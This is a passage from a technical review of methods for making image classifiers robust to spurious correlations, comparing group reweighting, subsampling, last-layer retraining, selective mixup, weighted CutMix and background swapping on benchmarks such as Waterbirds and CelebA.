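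Most surprisingly, standard training was 22 points more accurate on Waterbirds and 32 points more accurate on CelebA than in the earlier comparison. Group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds fell from 28 points to 1.6. Idrissi and colleagues tuned batch size, among other settings, and their best standard network for Waterbirds used batches of four images, compared with 128 in the earlier work. No experiment isolates the cause, but tuning clearly accounts for some of the gains credited to rebalancing.

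Both teams used group labels for tuning, because they chose their networks by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. The labels mattered more for choosing a network than for training it. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, averaged over four datasets, two of which contain text.

### Why reweighting fails in a network that fits everything

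Subsampling and reweighting can produce the same group proportions, but they affect large networks differently. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied networks of increasing size, dividing each image's loss by its group's share of the data.

On CelebA, the smallest network reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Larger networks fitted every training image and had higher average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy fell below 40%. The Waterbirds experiment used simpler classifiers trained on fixed features. A small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, while models that fitted every training image reached at most 57.6%.

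The last layer of a typical classifier performs logistic regression. If some boundary separates the classes perfectly, training this layer without a penalty on large weights gradually approaches the max-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training images. Multiplying an image's loss by 20 doesn't change its position, so the final boundary stays the same. Menon and colleagues had made a similar point about reweighting classes.

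The boundary tends to follow the background because training tends to choose the rule with the fewest exceptions. A network that fits every training image must memorise the ones its general rule gets wrong, for instance by using accidental details of each image. Memorising requires larger weights, and training favours solutions with small weights.

Suppose that a bird's shape is unclear in 10% of the Waterbirds images. A rule based on shape then has about 480 exceptions, while a rule based on background has only 240 (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land). Reweighting changes neither count. Group subsampling leaves 224 images, with about 22 exceptions to the shape rule and 112 to the background rule, so the shape rule now has fewer exceptions.

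Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with one object feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that it can use for memorising. If w is the model's list of weights, n_min the number of minority images and n the number of all images, they show that

‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ n_min / σ² for some model that ignores the object feature

‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ n / σ² for every model that ignores the spurious feature

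where the γs are constants and σ² sets the size of the noise. When minority images are rare enough, the first model has the smaller weights. The theorem requires more than 99.9% of the images to be in the majority groups, and a spurious feature that is much less noisy than the object feature. Under those conditions, a large enough model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. In simulations with a 90% majority, large models still did much worse than small ones on the worst group, but with equal groups they did better.

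The prediction about subsampling also held on the real images. A large network trained on 3.4% of the CelebA data reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 74.4% for the best reweighted network trained on all of it. Their average accuracies were almost the same, at 88.9% and 88.7%.

In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) give another reason for discarding data. They prove that it can help a max-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A large group is then likely to contain more extreme images than a small one, and these can push the boundary towards the small group.

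Reweighting can still work if training stops early. In one pass over Waterbirds with equal sampling from the groups, the network trains on each waterbird on land about 21 times but on only about 29% of the landbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues point out that this amounts to subsampling. With longer training, the network trains on the remaining majority images too. In their experiments, the accuracy of the reweighted networks peaked early and then declined, while group subsampling was much more stable.

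### When class balancing helps or harms

Class balancing needs no attribute labels, so it is the obvious choice when nobody has recorded the groups. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that its effect depends on the method and the dataset. Subsampling the classes substantially lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the harm came from sampling rare classes more often or weighting their loss more heavily.

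The group counts explain the result on Waterbirds. Cutting the landbirds to 1,113 leaves only about 56 of the 184 on water, so the method discards most of an already small minority group. The waterbirds on land remain as rare as before. Group subsampling also cuts the landbirds on water to 56, but it removes nearly all the majority images too, so the classifier no longer benefits from relying on the background.

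On CelebA, class subsampling removes only people who are not blond, so it keeps every blond man. Class reweighting keeps every image, but training uses each blond face 5.7 times as often as each other face. With reweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on, probably because the network memorised the few blond men. This is compatible with the 3.2-point gain that Idrissi and colleagues found for class reweighting, since they stopped each network at its best point on the validation set.

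In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) balanced the known groups directly, but performance on CelebA still fell dramatically during training with both forms of reweighting.

### The network may already know the bird

The strongest case for rebalancing is that standard training already teaches the network what a waterbird looks like, and that only the final layer gives the background too much weight. If so, a small amount of balanced data should be enough to correct that layer.

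*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* tested how well biased networks recognise birds by replacing the backgrounds of test images with plain grey. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% on those with grey backgrounds, almost as high as networks trained on balanced backgrounds (94.7%) or only on grey backgrounds (95.5%). Even a network trained with no minority groups reached 94% on the grey-background images.

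The same work found that a network's score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Reducing the background's contribution would therefore correct many errors without changing how the network recognises birds.

The method that follows from this, deep feature reweighting, trains a network normally and freezes everything except the last layer. It then fits a new last layer by logistic regression on held-out images, with the same number from each group. A penalty reduces the new layer's reliance on unnecessary features. The method averages ten of these fits, each on a different balanced subset. Kang and colleagues' classifier retraining is similar, but it balances classes instead of groups and reuses the training images.

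| Training | Waterbirds: worst group | Average | CelebA: worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| New last layer | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

These results are about as good as group DRO's, although the method needs group labels only for the held-out images. They are also strong evidence that the frozen network already represented the object's features, because the new layer had no other input.

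The features may not have come from Waterbirds, though, because all these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. Tests without pretraining used the paired images from the work on simplicity bias. Even when the simple half always matched the label, a new last layer could recover the complicated half if it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck.

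Features can also disappear before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and reported significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

For some cues, retraining the last layer achieves only part of what full training can. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, and an ordinary one classified by shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

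Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, therefore change the features as well as the last layer. They derive a formula for the error on the worst group, which in the usual case is

error = Φ( ½ (reliance on spurious features) − ½ (reliance on object features) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Each reliance is the product of two quantities: how far apart the features of the relevant groups are, and how closely the last layer follows that difference. For the spurious part, the comparison is between images of the same class on different backgrounds. Last-layer retraining can change only how closely the layer follows the difference, but training the features can also shrink the difference itself.

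Their method adds both reliances to the worst-group loss, one as a penalty and the other as a reward. It reached worst-group accuracies of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. Last-layer retraining had already reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, so changing the features brought no clear benefit there. Their comparison lists group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, a figure taken from *Change is Hard*. That is almost 13 points below the original group DRO result, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

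### Why retraining the last layer works

Last-layer retraining had appeared to help even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training images. This was puzzling because the retrained layer should learn the same shortcut. Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point. The majority groups would largely determine that point, and retraining on held-out images, whose features had not collapsed, might then produce a fairer decision boundary.

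The evidence went against this idea. Features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and the new layer was still far from the max-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps.

They then varied the balance of both the training images and the images held out for retraining, while keeping the amount of data fixed. The minority groups ranged from 5% of the majority groups' size to equal size. To make the comparison fair, the ordinary networks also trained on the images that the other networks held out. Retraining gave substantial gains only when the held-out images were better balanced than the training images, and it hurt when they were less balanced. Without any class balancing or other intervention, retraining brought no clear improvement on the standard datasets.

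Worst-group accuracy after retraining was also very close to that of a network trained from the start on data with the same balance as the held-out set. This supports the claim about features, since biased training had evidently not damaged them. But the correction comes from the balance of the data rather than from the two-stage procedure itself.

Researchers achieved some earlier successes with better-balanced data, without drawing attention to the balance. In the Waterbirds validation set, which they often use for retraining, each class is split evenly between land and water backgrounds. If waterbirds are as common in this set as in the training set, about 140 of its roughly 1,200 images show waterbirds on land. Retraining on it would then add more than twice as many such images as the original training set contained.

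On CelebA, retraining the last layer with balanced classes could repair a network that reweighting had damaged. Hill and colleagues attribute this to freezing the features, which avoids the instability of training the whole network. When they balanced groups instead of classes, however, subsampling consistently did better than reweighting.

### Rebalancing needs labels and minority images

Someone must know or guess which attribute to balance, but the guess need not be perfect. In a test of group DRO on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy across the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct label and 37.8% for standard training. Lipstick worked because it is closely related to the label it replaced. Balancing on a label unrelated to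 the shortcut would not correct for it.

Several methods try to infer the minority images instead. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains another that sees the first one's mistakes more often. Idrissi and colleagues found that it reached 85.6% on Waterbirds and 75.6% on CelebA, no better than their well-tuned standard training. Automatic feature reweighting retrains the last layer with each held-out image weighted in proportion to

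exp(−γp) / (number of held-out images in its class)

where p is the original network's probability for the correct class and γ sets the strength. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as an image of the same class with p = 0.9. If the network's mistakes are mostly birds on unusual backgrounds, this brings the groups closer to balance.

As with invariant feature learning, low confidence can have other causes, and Waterbirds is known to contain wrong labels. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, try to improve the guess by having the network estimate the evidence for each class. When retraining the classifier, they weight misclassified images according to the uncertainty in this estimate.

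Rebalancing also requires images from the minority groups. Weighting and subsampling cannot balance an empty group, and selective mixup, which chooses images to blend by class and attribute, needs examples too. A few images may be enough to fill a group, but they limit what balancing can correct. All 56 training images of waterbirds on land show one of two kinds of forest, and the test images use the same two kinds. High worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds therefore shows that a classifier can ignore those forests, but it could still misclassify a waterbird on a different land background, such as a gull in a car park.

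## Selective mixup and weighted CutMix: is it the mixing or the sampling?

Rebalancing repeats or discards images without altering them, while selective mixup uses the same group labels to choose which images to blend. Blending might teach a classifier something that rebalancing can't, but choosing the pairs also changes how often each group appears in training, and that change alone could explain the results.

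### How LISA chooses its pairs

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang et al., 2022) introduces LISA, which blends images and labels with the ordinary mixup formula but picks each pair by one of two rules.

- **Same class, different attribute.** A waterbird on water is blended with a waterbird on land. The result shows some of each background, and its label is simply "waterbird".
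- **Same attribute, different class.** A waterbird on land is blended with a landbird on land. The background is land throughout, but the label might be 70% waterbird or 30%, depending on the proportions of the blend.

Yao and colleagues argue that the background predicts the label poorly in both cases, so the network has to use the bird. LISA applies each rule half the time on Waterbirds and CelebA, and on CelebA it combines the images with CutMix instead of mixup.

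The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. "Upweighted" means small groups count for more, and "random pairs" means mixup on Waterbirds and CutMix on CelebA.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.7 | 47.8 |
| Upweighted, no mixing | 88.0 | 83.3 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 87.2 |
| Random pairs | 56.2 | 46.4 |
| Random pairs, upweighted | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| Pairs within one group | 68.0 | 58.3 |
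| Pairs within one group, upweighted | 87.1 | 87.8 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 89.3 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that LISA works by cancelling spurious correlations, because it beats both random pairs and pairs within one group. On Waterbirds it beats random pairs by 33 points, but upweighting the random pairs gains 29 of those points. On CelebA, upweighting gains 42 of the 43 points. LISA also balances the groups, because each training step draws a batch from every one. The fair comparison is therefore with the upweighted versions, which LISA beats by 1.3 to 3.6 points.

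On Waterbirds, LISA also reduced how much the classifier's scores for a class differ between backgrounds. The KL divergence between the score distributions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 1.89 with standard training to 0.13 with LISA. This is direct evidence that LISA weakened the link between background and class. But the comparison did not include an upweighted classifier, so it doesn't show whether the blending was responsible.

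### Choosing pairs rebalances the data

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, pointed out that a pairing rule is also a sampling rule. Suppose that 90% of the images show tractors and 10% show harvesters, and that every image must have a partner from the other class. Each pair then contains one tractor and one harvester, so each class supplies half the images. In general, if a class has a share p of the data, it supplies the first image with probability p and the partner with probability 1 − p. Its average share is

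(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

With more than two classes, the shares become more even but not equal. For example, an 80/10/10 split becomes 45/27.5/27.5 if each partner's class is chosen evenly from the other two.

The effect on groups matters more for spurious correlations. The next table gives each group's percentage share under several pairing rules, calculated from the Waterbirds training counts. These shares are within two percentage points of those Teney and colleagues measured.

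| Pairing rule | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairing | 73.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| Different class, any background | 47.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Same class, different background | 38.4 | 38.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Same background, different class | 37.1 | 12.9 | 37.1 | 12.9 |

Pairing different classes without regard to background is equivalent to class balancing, and it leaves 95% of each class on its usual background. Both of LISA's rules weaken the link between class and background much more. One rule pairs different classes on the same background, which makes waterbirds and landbirds equally common on each background, so the background no longer predicts the class.

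Teney and colleagues credit only this rule with breaking the association, but the same-class rule also breaks it because it puts half of each class on each background. The class imbalance remains, with 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird. Both of LISA's rules would therefore remove the correlation from the training data even without any blending.

### Keeping the pairs but not blending them

To separate the effect of mixing from that of sampling, Teney and colleagues chose pairs as selective mixup does but added both images to the training batch without blending them. They dropped half the images at random to keep the batch the same size. Any difference from standard training must therefore come from the sampling. They ran each method nine times, and they reran all the baselines in their own code because published results for supposedly identical methods varied considerably.

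On Waterbirds, mixing images added no benefit. Blending random pairs did worse than standard training, while sampling all four groups equally often did far better. The best form of selective mixup, which pairs images of different classes on the same background, matched this rebalancing but did not beat it. The pairing rules also ranked in a similar order whether or not the images were blended.

The main Waterbirds test trained a linear classifier on frozen features, so it could have missed an improvement in the features themselves. However, training the whole network with a few of the methods gave similar results.

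Mixing did help on Yearbook, a collection of American school portraits labelled male or female. The networks trained on portraits from 1930 to 1970 and were tested on later ones. Blending portraits of the same class raised accuracy on the hardest test period. Pairing within a class doesn't change the class proportions, so this gain came from the mixing. Adding class-balanced sampling gave the best result, which suggests the two effects are separate and can be combined.

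The other three datasets contain text or hospital records, and the results varied:

| Dataset | Choosing pairs without blending | Effect of adding the blending |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Matched the best selective mixup | None for the best rule |
| Yearbook | Helped when the classes differed | Helped for pairs of the same class |
| Preprint titles, 172 categories | Helped | Helped further |
| Hospital readmissions | Helped, like class balancing | Helped slightly |
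| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | Helped with the best rule | Made the best rule worse |

On the preprint titles, mixing raised accuracy by roughly the same amount however the pairs were chosen. On CivilComments, no form of selective mixup beat sampling every combination of class and attribute equally often.

### When the resampling does harm

If the benefit comes from more even sampling, it should depend on the test data being more even than the training data. Measuring worst-group accuracy has the same effect as using more even test data, because the metric ignores how common each group is. On Yearbook, the class shares become more even over time.

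Teney and colleagues tested the prediction by reversing Yearbook, training on the later portraits and testing on the earlier ones. This made the test data less balanced than the training data, and the methods that had helped before now hurt performance. The blending had not changed, so this is strong evidence that sampling matters. A selective mixup score on a benchmark may therefore not carry over to a setting where the common classes stay common.

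The paper's conclusions became more cautious between versions. In the 2023 version, the evidence "strongly suggests" that resampling is the main cause of the gains. In the final version, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024) write that resampling explains some of the gains, and that the effects of mixing and resampling are additive and largely independent. The final wording fits the results better, given what mixing added on Yearbook and the preprint titles.

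### Other comparisons of mixing and oversampling

The strongest published case for mixing came a year before this challenge, in *Just Mix Once* (Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, 2022), which blends each minority image with a majority image of the same class. Given the true minority labels, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA. Just Train Twice, which repeats the minority images instead, reached 75.9% and 57.2% with the same labels.

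But the two methods also sample differently. Pairing each minority image with a majority image puts half of each class on each background, whereas Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that Just Train Twice can repeat minority images far too often. Properly balanced sampling without mixing had reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. In their main experiments, where the minority images had to be inferred, mixing images in proportions drawn from a uniform distribution did worse than Just Train Twice. They improved the results by giving the minority image more weight for half of the training, which again changes how much each group contributes.

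Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, compare the methods mathematically for a network whose last layer is retrained. They model the features of each group as a cloud of points with the same shape. Let Δ_D be the difference between the two classes on the same background, and Δ_C the difference between the two backgrounds within a class. If the classes are equally common and each minority group has a share π₀ of the images, the average features of the two classes differ by

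Δ_D − (1 − 4π₀) Δ_C

The second term is the spurious part. When each minority group is 2.5% of the data, 90% of the background difference remains between the class averages. The term disappears when the four groups are equal in size, so that π₀ is 1/4. It also disappears when every blend combines two images of the same class with different backgrounds, because each class's average background is then halfway between the two.

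Blending also changes the spread of the points, but this doesn't affect the worst-group error if the object and background differences are independent in a suitable sense. Subsampling, upweighting and same-class mixing all reach the same error, which is lower than standard training's.

Tests on real images roughly agreed. The table gives worst-group error, so lower is better.

| Last layer retrained with | Waterbirds | CelebA |
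|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.5 | 56.7 |
| Groups subsampled | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Groups upweighted | 10.0 | 21.7 |
| Same-class mixing across attributes | 10.0 | 22.9 |

These results support the view that balance is what matters, at least for the last layer, but mixing may still improve the features when the whole network is trained. CelebA is the least settled case, because Yao and colleagues report 83.3% with upweighting alone and 88.0% after adding CutMix with random pairs. The 83.3% and its corresponding average accuracy exactly match the earlier results from Sagawa and colleagues, so they may not come from the same code as the 88.0% result. Teney and colleagues did not test CelebA.

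Later papers have mostly cited the resampling explanation without testing it. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) notes that resampling often comes close to mixup-based methods, and *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) notes that LISA's gain might come from implicit balancing. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* also attributes equal class shares to same-class pairs, but pairs of different classes produce them.

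Small differences on Waterbirds deserve little weight in this debate. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) excludes the dataset because some of its attribute labels are wrong, its smallest training group has only 56 images, and existing methods already score about as high as they can. LISA's 1.2-point lead over upweighting is well within that uncertainty.

### Weighting CutMix by the rarity of attributes

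LISA needs a label for the suspected attribute. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (Ma and colleagues) instead estimates many attributes automatically and uses them to decide which images CutMix should combine. It also scores the rarity of attributes in 12 datasets.

The 20 attribute types have more than 300 possible values in total. For each value, CLIP compares a short description, such as "The photo is Brown", with the images in ImageNet-21k, a very large photograph collection. The closest image becomes the reference for that value. For each attribute type, a new image then gets the value whose reference image it most resembles.

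Ma and colleagues compare images with reference images because words such as "beige" and "brown" are close in meaning even though the colours look different. But a reference image shows more than one attribute. If the reference for "brown" happened to show a bear, other bears might count as brown whatever their colour.

An image's compositional attribute scarcity, r, is the sum of its 20 rarity ranks, with rank 1 for the most common value in the class. The method draws image i with probability

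p_i = r_i^b / Σ_k r_k^b

where b = 1.2 worked best. An image with a score of 200 is therefore 2.3 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 100. CutMix then combines images from the resulting batch, so both the main image and the pasted patch tend to have rare attributes.

On ImageNet, weighted CutMix raised the average score from 124.6 to 129.8 and lowered the standard deviation, which CutMix alone had barely changed, from 37.6 to 29.3. That drop is surprisingly large for such mild weights. If the scores followed a bell curve, weighting alone would lower the standard deviation only to about 36. The way blended images were scored may account for the rest of the drop.

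Ma and colleagues divided the test images by score to see which ones benefit. The table shows the accuracy a ResNeXt-50 network gained on ImageNet from adding the weights to three kinds of augmentation. FMix combines irregular regions instead of rectangles, and SaliencyMix selects patches that stand out visually.

| Augmentation | Least rare 30% | Middle 30% | Rarest 40% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
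| CutMix | +0.98 | +1.07 | +3.54 | +1.18 |
| FMix | +0.64 | +1.87 | +2.61 | +1.58 |
| SaliencyMix | +2.68 | +3.06 | +4.89 | +3.07 |

Accuracy on the rarest images rose from 30.25% with plain CutMix to 33.79% with weighted CutMix, and the accuracy gap between the rarest and least rare images narrowed from 46.1 to 43.5 points. RandAugment had widened the corresponding gap on ImageNet-GLT. Because both versions use CutMix, the improvement must come from the sampling. But no run used weighted sampling without CutMix, so the experiment can't show whether the mixing is needed.

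### Some of the reported gains are impossible

On CIFAR-100, adding the weights to FMix with a ResNet-18 network reportedly raised accuracy by 2.58 points on the least rare images, 4.27 on the middle ones and 5.80 on the rarest. The reported overall gain is only 1.55 points. If the three subsets make up the test set, the overall gain must lie between the smallest and largest subset gains. With a 30/30/40 split it should be

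0.3 × 2.58 + 0.3 × 4.27 + 0.4 × 5.80 = 4.4 points

The problem seems to be the overall accuracy reported for FMix without weights, which is 51.3%, although the subset accuracies imply 48.4%. With weights, the implied and reported accuracies are nearly the same, at 52.8% and 52.9%.

Other results have similar problems. On DTD, a collection of textures, one network is listed as 99.61% accurate overall but no more than 95.22% accurate on any subset. On ImageNet, the subset results for CutMix imply an overall gain of 2.0 points, but the reported gain is 1.18. A further test compares networks based on CLIP and DINOv2, but all twelve gains listed for CLIP are identical to those for ResNet-18 in the main results.

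The rarest images gained the most in most comparisons, so the direction of the effect is plausible, but the sizes are unreliable. The results also do not show that the classifiers relied less on a spurious attribute, because the scores rank attributes within each class without accounting for whether the same attribute is common in other classes.

The weights are also mild. On ImageNet, an image scoring one standard deviation above the average is about 2.1 times as likely to be drawn as one scoring one standard deviation below it. Drawing the Waterbirds groups equally often makes each waterbird on land 62 times as likely to be drawn as each landbird on land. If tractors outside fields were 2.1 times as likely to be drawn as tractors in fields, the share of tractors in fields would fall from 90% to 81%. With half the harvesters still in fields, a field would favour tractor over harvester by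 1.6 to 1 instead of 1.8 to 1.

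## Pasting objects onto swapped backgrounds

Cutting a waterbird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a forest background can create a combination that the training set lacks, whereas rebalancing and selective mixup can only use combinations already in it. Doing the same to test images shows how much a classifier depends on the background.

### The Background Challenge

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a test of this kind from ImageNet-9, which groups 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them into new versions of the test set, now called the Background Challenge. In Mixed-Same, each object stands on a background from another image of its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from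 a randomly chosen class. In Mixed-Next, it always comes from the next class in a fixed order, so it consistently points to the wrong answer. Their measure of background reliance is

BG-Gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background, which could lower accuracy by themselves. Both mixed sets have these flaws, so subtracting one set's accuracy from the other's largely cancels their effect.

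A ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on an enlarged ImageNet-9 scored 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 14.3 points. The gap was only 6.0 points for a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Splitting the nine classes into 144 narrower ones reduced the gap by just 2.3 points. Using 16 times as many training images hardly changed it, as one would expect if the correlation comes from how people photograph the classes.

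Training on randomly swapped backgrounds worked much better, raising accuracy by 17.3 points on Mixed-Rand and 22.3 points on Mixed-Next and almost closing the gap. The new classifier predicted the right class from the background alone about 15% of the time, close to the 11% expected by chance. It was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful cue.

MaskTune (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022), which doesn't separate objects from backgrounds, narrowed the gap less. It hides the parts of each training image that most influenced a trained network, then trains the network for one more epoch so that it has to use other features. The resulting gap was 12.5 points, compared with about 14 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

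### CutMix widened the gap

*Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2021) used the Background Challenge to compare generic and targeted augmentation. The networks first learned features without labels, by giving similar features to two altered crops of the same photograph. Two crops usually share a background, so the networks could easily succeed by matching backgrounds. A simple classifier then learned the nine classes from these features.

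Their targeted method, background mixup, blends an image x₁ with a background b₂ taken from another image:

x = m × x₁ + (1 − m) × b₂

The map m gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, with high values in the regions the network uses to distinguish the image from others. The object therefore stays mostly intact while its surroundings change, unlike in ordinary mixup. The table shows the BG-Gap in percentage points for two methods of learning without labels, MoCo v2 and BYOL.

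| Augmentation | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.64 | 21.27 |
| Mixup added | 20.17 | 22.34 |
| CutMix added | 22.43 | 23.28 |
| Background mixup added | 17.24 | 17.45 |
| Objects pasted using accurate masks | 12.53 | 14.44 |

CutMix widened the gap by about two points, which is three to five times the standard deviation across standard training runs. It also raised accuracy on background-only images by about three points, so the networks had learned more from backgrounds. Mixup had no consistent effect.

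The best way to paste objects depended on the quality of the cut-outs. When Mo and colleagues turned their own maps into hard outlines and pasted the objects, the gaps were 18.73 and 19.32, worse than with soft blending. But hard pasting did best when the masks were accurate.

### Removing the object as well

The factual and counterfactual edits that Zhou and colleagues used to learn score corrections appear earlier, in a method for ordinary training. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, assume that every training image comes with a mask or box around the object. They keep the original images and add a factual copy of each, with a changed background, and a counterfactual copy, with the object filled in. The loss has one term for each version:

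L = −log P(y | original) − log P(y | factual) − log(1 − P(y | counterfactual))

Chang and colleagues compared each object's Mixed-Next image with its original to separate reliance on the background from general accuracy. They measured how much the new background raised the predicted probability of the class that background came from. The table gives this increase in percentage points, next to accuracy in per cent.

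| Training on ImageNet-9 | Original images | Mixed-Next | Increase due to the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0 | 47.5 | 10.1 |
| Factual copies, background pixels shuffled | 83.5 | 53.3 | 9.2 |
| Counterfactual copies, object replaced by a generative model | 80.5 | 50.0 | 7.4 |
| Both, with a penalty on sensitivity to the background | 81.9 | 55.5 | 6.8 |

Factual copies raised accuracy more, but counterfactual copies did more to reduce the influence of the background. Chang and colleagues conclude that factual copies help partly by teaching the network more about the objects. A higher score on swapped backgrounds can therefore reflect better object recognition as well as weaker reliance on the background, even when the test was designed to measure only that reliance.

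They also tested the penalty on background sensitivity by itself. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty gave the best overlap between the bird and the regions that influenced the prediction, but accuracy on birds with unusual backgrounds fell from 76.1% to 72.4%. This supports the earlier doubt about activation maps, since a map can shift onto the object without the classifier becoming more robust. Combining both kinds of copy with a weaker penalty raised accuracy on the same birds to 90.6%, while mixup left it almost unchanged at 76.7%.

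### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Accurate masks for a whole training set are expensive. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) instead trains a small network to find the objects. Its method, AutoBackSwap, has three steps.

1. **Detection.** A person marks the object on a coarse 16 × 16 grid in a few hundred images. A small network learns from these to estimate, for every patch of every training image, the probability that it contains the object.
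2. **Infilling.** The method removes the object, and a generative model called AOT-GAN fills the hole to make a complete background.
3. **Recombination.** During training, the method rotates, resizes and moves each object at random and pastes it onto a randomly drawn background. The classifier trains on these composites with the ordinary loss.

For Waterbirds, one person labelled 287 images, about 6% of the training set, in just over four hours. For the other datasets, Roder and Schweighofer simulated this labelling on 400 images by reducing masks from SAM 3, a large general-purpose segmentation model, to the same coarse grid.

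The detector uses two probability thresholds. Only patches with a high probability count as part of the pasted object, which keeps out the old background. When making backgrounds, the method also removes patches with lower probabilities, which keeps out pieces of the old object.

The method needs no background labels. It picks a class at random, then picks a background from that class's images. On Waterbirds, half the backgrounds come from waterbird photographs, of which 95% show water, and half come from landbird photographs, of which 5% show water. A bird of either class so has a 50% chance of being pasted onto a water background.

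In the tractor example, tractors and harvesters would both appear in fields 70% of the time, halfway between 90% and 50%. The background ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1, but the class ratio would stay at 9 because the method draws objects in their original proportions. The classifier would still need class balancing to label the typical harvester correctly.

### Waterbirds without any exceptions

Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with all four groups, and again without the 240 images in the minority groups, which left every waterbird on a water background and every landbird on a land background. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. "Average" is ordinary accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of common and unusual backgrounds.

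| Training | All groups: worst group | Average | No minority groups: worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 68.4 |
| With mixup, CutMix and colour jitter | 74.3 | 87.4 | 15.9 | 61.5 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 90.7 | 94.3 | 15.1 | 60.1 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 94.8 | 27.6 | 65.3 |
| Method of Chang and colleagues | 85.7 | 95.7 | 79.1 | 91.4 |
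| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |

With all groups present, AutoBackSwap beat last-layer retraining by 2.3 points in worst-group accuracy. Without the minority groups, balancing the groups only balances the classes, and last-layer retraining and group DRO both did worse than standard training. AutoBackSwap lost less than one point because it creates the missing combinations of object and background. This is strong evidence that swapping breaks the link between class and background, since the original photographs contained no counterexamples to it.

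The method of Chang and colleagues scored 13 points lower than AutoBackSwap, even though it had exact masks for every training image. The reason may be that it also trains on the original images, in which the background remains a perfect cue, whereas AutoBackSwap trains only on composites, but no experiment isolates this factor. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet-50, the difference grew to 44 points (45.5% against 89.8%), although nobody retuned the methods for the new network.

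This comparison disadvantages group DRO more than the earlier ones did. To avoid using background labels, Roder and Schweighofer stopped almost every method at its best average accuracy on the validation images. Idrissi and colleagues had found that choosing networks this way can lower worst-group accuracy by 10 points or more, and group DRO originally reached 91.4%. However, Roder and Schweighofer did rely partly on worst-group accuracy, which requires background labels, to choose settings such as the learning rate. They chose these settings on the version of Waterbirds with all groups, then reused them for the version without minority groups.

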